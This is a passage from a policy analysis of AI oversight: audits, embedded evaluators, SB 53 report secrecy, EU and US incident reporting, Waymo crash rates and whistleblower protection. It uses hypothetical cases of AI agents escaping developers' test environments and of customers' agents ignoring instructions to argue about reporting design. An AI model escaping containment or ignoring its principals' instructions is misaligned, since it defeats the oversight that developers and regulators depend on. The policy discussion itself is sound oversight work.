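Auditors who are both qualified and independent may be hard to find. Chen went to Cal OES, another writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they suggest that the pool of qualified people is small and that companies compete strongly for them.

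Investigative powers complement audits. A subpoena can obtain emails and meeting notes that no reporting form would cover, but the investigator has to know what to ask for, and the company can contest each demand. In September, 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, asked Congress for government-led incident investigations with direct access to companies' books and records, and with public findings. This would be faster than issuing a subpoena after every incident, but an investigation would still start only after an incident had occurred.

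Government evaluators based inside companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, would shorten the delay most. If an official could watch a new model's tests as they ran, *d* in the formula would fall from 90 days to perhaps one or two. But the drawbacks would be serious. Each company would need several evaluators with rare skills. They would see its most valuable secrets, might later want to work there, and could come to share its view of what is safe. Rotating them between companies would reduce the last risk but spread the secrets further. A good audit once a year might be enough for a company whose research has barely accelerated, but the case for permanent evaluators grows with *k*.

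### An office created in one line

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal government many of these tools, including licensed outside assessors and the power to restrict a developer's internal use of a model. It would have assigned almost all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill created this office only in a single line of its definitions, and gave it no budget, no special hiring powers and very little scope to charge fees.

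Within 180 days, this office would have had to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set up licensing for assessors, define which model changes count as substantial, and open channels for incident and risk reports. The June draft had given similar work to CAISI, an existing body. It provided $100 million a year for three years and allowed CAISI to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. California's governor proposed about $2.8 million a year for SB 53, including eight positions and $2.2 million at the Department of Justice.

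Congress can fund an office separately, so the omission would not necessarily have stopped it from working. But an agency that has to find a leader, staff and money before it can write rules would probably miss a 180-day deadline, as CISA missed its deadlines for cyber incident reporting. For the regulator in Trahan's revised bill, a budget and the ability to hire engineers will matter as much as the wording of the triggers.

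### Secrecy and scrutiny

The California Legislature says at the end of SB 53 that reports should be kept secret because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason in the first days after an escape, when a company that has found a flaw in its containment should be able to tell the state before attackers or other agents can read about it. Secrecy may also make reports more candid, since engineers can describe a failure to two officials without worrying about press coverage.

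On the other hand, those two officials may be the only outsiders who ever read the report. If they misunderstand it, no independent scientist will notice. If Cal OES ignores a serious warning, the public can't find out through a records request, the usual way to expose such a failure. Other developers also won't be prompted to search their own records, as they were by news of the Hugging Face intrusion.

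The Legislature's reason for exempting reports from the public records law also weakens with time, yet SB 53's exemption never expires. Once a company has fixed the vulnerability and warned anyone affected, describing how the agents got out endangers few people. A better rule would keep the first report secret and publish a description, without security details or trade secrets, after the repair or after a fixed period such as 90 days. Cal OES could extend the period if it gave a reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes plants' event reports, and operators have kept filing them because the law requires it.

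Internal-use summaries should stay confidential for longer, because figures on research methods may help a rival for years. But Cal OES could publish when each large developer last sent a summary and the schedule it chose. Competitors would learn nothing useful from this, and outsiders could see if a company had switched from quarterly to yearly reports just as its research was speeding up.

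## Incident reports and employee channels when AI spreads through the economy

If AI's largest effects come from wide use, secrecy at a few developers matters much less, because most of the harm happens outside those companies. A hospital's triage tool might send a sick patient home, a lender's model might turn down good applicants, or a driverless car might hit a cyclist. Patients, applicants, police officers and insurers often see the damage before the company that trained the model does, but each sees only one or a few cases. The hard part is counting the cases, working out whether AI caused them, and comparing the total with what happened before.

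Suppose doctors misdiagnose 1% of patients with a certain infection, and a new AI tool raises this to 1.2%. A hospital that treats 2,000 such patients a year would go from about 20 misdiagnoses to 24. The yearly number varies by four or five by chance, so the hospital probably wouldn't notice the increase. Across 100 hospitals, the total would rise from 2,000 to 2,400, far more than chance could explain. But nobody could identify the 400 extra patients, because each misdiagnosis has only a one in six chance of being due to the tool.

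On the research-led path, one detailed report of an escape can change an official's view of a developer, but when AI spreads through the economy, a regulator would learn almost nothing from one report of a misdiagnosis. Three facts about each hospital would be more useful: how many patients it treated, how many it misdiagnosed, and when it started using the AI tool.

### What SB 53's channels catch and miss

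Parts of SB 53 are also useful when AI spreads through the economy. If a criminal used a public chatbot's expert-level help to make a biological weapon that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it. A developer must also report the theft of its model's weights if the theft leads to death or injury, and it may be the only one able to recognise its model behind an attack. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies however many users a model has. It doesn't cover everyday claims, so if a developer understated how often its model gets drug doses wrong, regulators would have to rely on consumer protection law.

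Most harm from wide use of AI falls outside SB 53's reporting duty. A hospital, bank or trucking company that uses AI without training a frontier model has no duties under the law. The model's developer does, but it would probably not have to report a thousand deaths each caused by bad medical advice in a separate conversation, because no single incident comes near the catastrophic threshold.

Incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to report. Developers usually can't see what people do with these models, so they may never discover an incident. The person running the model normally has no duty to report anything, and a criminal would ignore such a duty. Police, banks and victims would have to supply the evidence.

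Extending the developer's duty to every harm would not solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making model developers responsible for risks in particular settings, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to know them all. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made a similar objection to SB 53. That objection is much stronger here than it was for a developer's own internal models.

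### Incident databases and the news

Several databases collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The best known is the AI Incident Database, and the OECD runs another, the AI Incidents Monitor. They help researchers find examples and notice new kinds of failure, but they can't show how common a failure is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. If the press covered one in ten robotaxi mishaps but only one in 10,000 mistakes by hiring software, 100 mishaps and 100,000 hiring mistakes would each produce ten entries.

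Even well-documented cases are hard to count. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued two recalls. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in the public incident record The Machine Record, cites a report that they cover 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figure as 4,488. The Machine Record entry also describes a state ban and four separate events on freeways. One database might file those four events as a single incident and another as four.

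### The EU's duty for high-risk uses

The EU AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit decisions and education. Under Article 73, the company that provides the system must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. It normally has 15 days, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline can also run from when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A separate article requires deployers to tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

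Several details improve on SB 53. A provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

The causation requirement is the weakness, because the provider must report only once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the misdiagnosis example, it could argue that a one-in-six chance isn't a reasonable likelihood and report none of the 2,400 cases.

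The duty also has little to apply to yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The postponement did not mention Article 73, which formally kept its date of 2 August 2026. But the duty depends on a system being high-risk, so it probably has no practical effect before the classification rules apply.

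Under the European Union's amending regulation, a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, sell the same design for years, and never have to report an incident to the authorities under the Act.

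The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the duty and is trying to align it with the OECD's reporting framework, which could make countries easier to compare. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft.

### Regulators of particular industries

The United States has no equivalent law and relies mainly on the regulators of each industry. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. The malfunction rule covers near misses, which SB 53 mostly does not. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. These rules cover AI software that legally counts as a medical device, but usually not a general chatbot that a doctor consults. They also depend on hospitals noticing the harm, and hospitals' own systems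 missed about half of the harmful events that federal investigators found.

Europe's device rules are similar enough that Article 73 mostly relies on them. For AI in medical devices, the article requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so they don't have to report the same injury twice.

### How crash reports become a crash rate

Driverless cars are the best example of reporting on the deployment-led path, because crashes are easy to recognise and people have counted them for a long time. Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash caused certain injuries or damage. Reports of the worst crashes are due within five days, and the rest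 are due monthly.

The company must report even if it disputes or hasn't verified what happened, and it sends an update if it learns more. Nobody has to decide whether the software was at fault, which avoids the circularity of SB 53's deception clause.

A company that drives ten times as far as a competitor will probably have more crashes even if its cars are safer, so a fair comparison needs crash rates. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report the mileage or fleet sizes needed to calculate them. IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, has asked the agency to require standardised mileage figures.

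Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The rates in the table are its reported crashes divided by those miles. Waymo compares these rates with estimates for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
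| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 crashes with injuries. Waymo had about 182, or 841 fewer.

The human rate is less certain than Waymo's. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. The human benchmark varies greatly by location: it is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Both adjustments are reasonable, and the gap looks too large for either to account for it.

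The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the expected number for Waymo could be anywhere from one to nine, still far below 58. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

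Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the company's most public failures of 2026 happened. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). According to the DMV, three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

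The two recalls followed within days. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already recalled cars earlier in 2026 because some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, but that recall evidently did not end the problem.

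Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions. They were near-misses, so they don't appear in the injury rate. The 82% reduction can therefore be accurate and the ban justified, because a fleet may crash rarely on city streets and still be dangerous around road workers on a freeway.

Nobody knows how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the DMV couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often. It acted on a handful of incidents because one car at freeway speed could kill several workers, and that decision seems right. A regulator of widely used AI needs rates for common harms, but it also needs a way to act on a few alarming events before there are enough to calculate a rate. The DMV could restrict Waymo's permit until the company fixed the problem, but Cal OES has no such power over a frontier developer.

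The crash reports have weaknesses that an AI reporting system could easily repeat. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the description may be what researchers most need to understand a crash.

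Companies with better monitoring can also look worse. This matters most for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, because the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. If one manufacturer detected 95 of its cars' 100 reportable crashes and another detected 60 of 200, the second would look safer. AI companies would have the same problem unless the law set a minimum standard for monitoring.

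### What workers at deploying companies know

A researcher at a frontier developer may know a secret that only ten people share, but when a nurse sees an AI tool miss infections, nurses at other hospitals are probably seeing the same thing. The nurse can't inspect the model and may not know whether the misses are more common than before. But the nurse knows whether doctors check the tool's advice, how often they overrule it, and what managers did when staff complained, and the developer may know none of this.

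Some of these workers are likely to speak up because there are so many of them. If 400 nurses had seen the problem and each had only a 0.5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did. It would be harder for an official to then decide whether one nurse's account reflects a pattern. A researcher's disclosure may need much less corroboration, for example if it includes the log of an escape.

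American whistleblower laws and proposals differ in how well they cover such workers. In California, the nurse would have only the general rule, which covers breaches of health law but not dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. His office describes it as protecting "those developing and deploying AI", so a hospital worker could report that managers had ignored a specific danger to patients.

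The draft Great American AI Act would have barred only "AI companies" from retaliating, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The ban probably would not have applied to hospitals or banks.

This could have left a gap in the draft, because another section would have required ordinary employers to report AI's role in mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer's advance notice would have had to describe the AI and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. A human resources manager at an insurer who knew the estimate was false might have had no protection under the draft for saying so.

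### The argument that these policies help on either path

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for incident reporting and whistleblower protection as policies for an uncertain future. They think nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They list "adverse event reporting requirements" and whistleblower protections among the measures that would help "regardless of the future of AI".

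They also support open model releases and competition between developers, but leave these out of that category because they accept that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Reporting doesn't involve that trade-off. It also produces evidence about which future is arriving, which would be useful to both camps.

People who reject their view of AI may still accept the policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their picture of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong", but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct for different reasons. This only mildly supports reporting, since the remark is about their conclusions in general.

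Their standard is also weaker than the standard for a hedge, because a policy that is "at least not harmful" on one path might do nothing there to justify the burden it imposes.

### One reporting system or two

"Adverse event reporting" can describe very different duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices, including its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of incident count, and whether harm must already have happened. Research-led AI progress and the spread of AI through the economy call for different choices on nearly all seven.

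| | Research-led path | Deployment-led path |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model leaves its permitted environment, someone steals weights, or capability jumps | Injury or loss while an AI system was in use |
| Who reports | A few developers | Thousands of companies that sell or use AI |
| Recipient | A small technical office with secure storage | The regulator of each industry |
| Likely volume | Dozens of reports a year | Possibly hundreds of thousands |
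| What makes a report useful | A detailed account of the cause | Miles driven, patients treated or loans decided |
| Publication | Delayed, without security details | Routine, so that outsiders can check the rates |

A single queue for incident reports would work badly both for research-led AI progress and for AI spreading through the economy. If 5,000 hospitals each filed one AI report a week, the recipient would get 260,000 a year. Fifteen reports of AI escaping developers' test environments would be about one in every 17,000. A threshold high enough to keep the queue short, like SB 53's, would exclude almost all the hospital reports.

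The same institution could still run two systems. The EU's AI Office already receives serious-incident reports about the most capable general-purpose models. Orrick notes that it will also receive them about high-risk systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities will supervise most other companies that use AI. This division seems sensible, provided the offices share what they learn. If customers' agents kept ignoring instructions, that would be a warning about the developer's internal use of the same model, and customers could use a developer's report of an escape to decide what to check.

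Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about reporting as a type of policy, but their argument doesn't apply to every reporting law. SB 53's incident-reporting requirement would add little if AI's effects came mainly through hospitals and employers, and NHTSA's crash order provides no information about a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

A single whistleblower law comes closer to covering both paths than a single reporting law does. A reporting law has to list in advance which events must be reported, but a worker can recognise a danger that no legislator foresaw. A law as broad as Grassley's could protect both the nurse and the researcher, although they would need to take their evidence to different officials.

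### The cost to smaller firms

SB 53 costs small companies almost nothing, because few of them train frontier models. A reporting duty on everyone who uses AI would cost them more. If a report took ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour, five reports a year would cost $5,000. That is 1% of revenue for a clinic that takes in $500,000, but 0.0005% for a hospital group that takes in $1 billion. The clinic might also have to pay for monitoring it doesn't have, or might decide to give up the AI tool. If the tool would have helped patients, losing it could do more harm than the incidents the duty revealed.

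Regulators have reduced the burden on companies. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, let one company report a crash on behalf of several, and set a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes. The EU has extended simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees, within certain financial limits. Orrick's list of the EU concessions does not include an exemption from incident reporting.

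Exempting small users would save money, but it would hide failures that happen mainly in small clinics or firms. It would usually be better to give the main duty to report to the company that sells the tool, and ask its customers only for a short notice when something goes wrong. A vendor that supplies 3,000 clinics could combine their notices, and it often already knows how many patients the tool has assessed, so it could calculate an incident rate that no single clinic could. This wouldn't work for a clinic that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because there is no vendor to do the counting.
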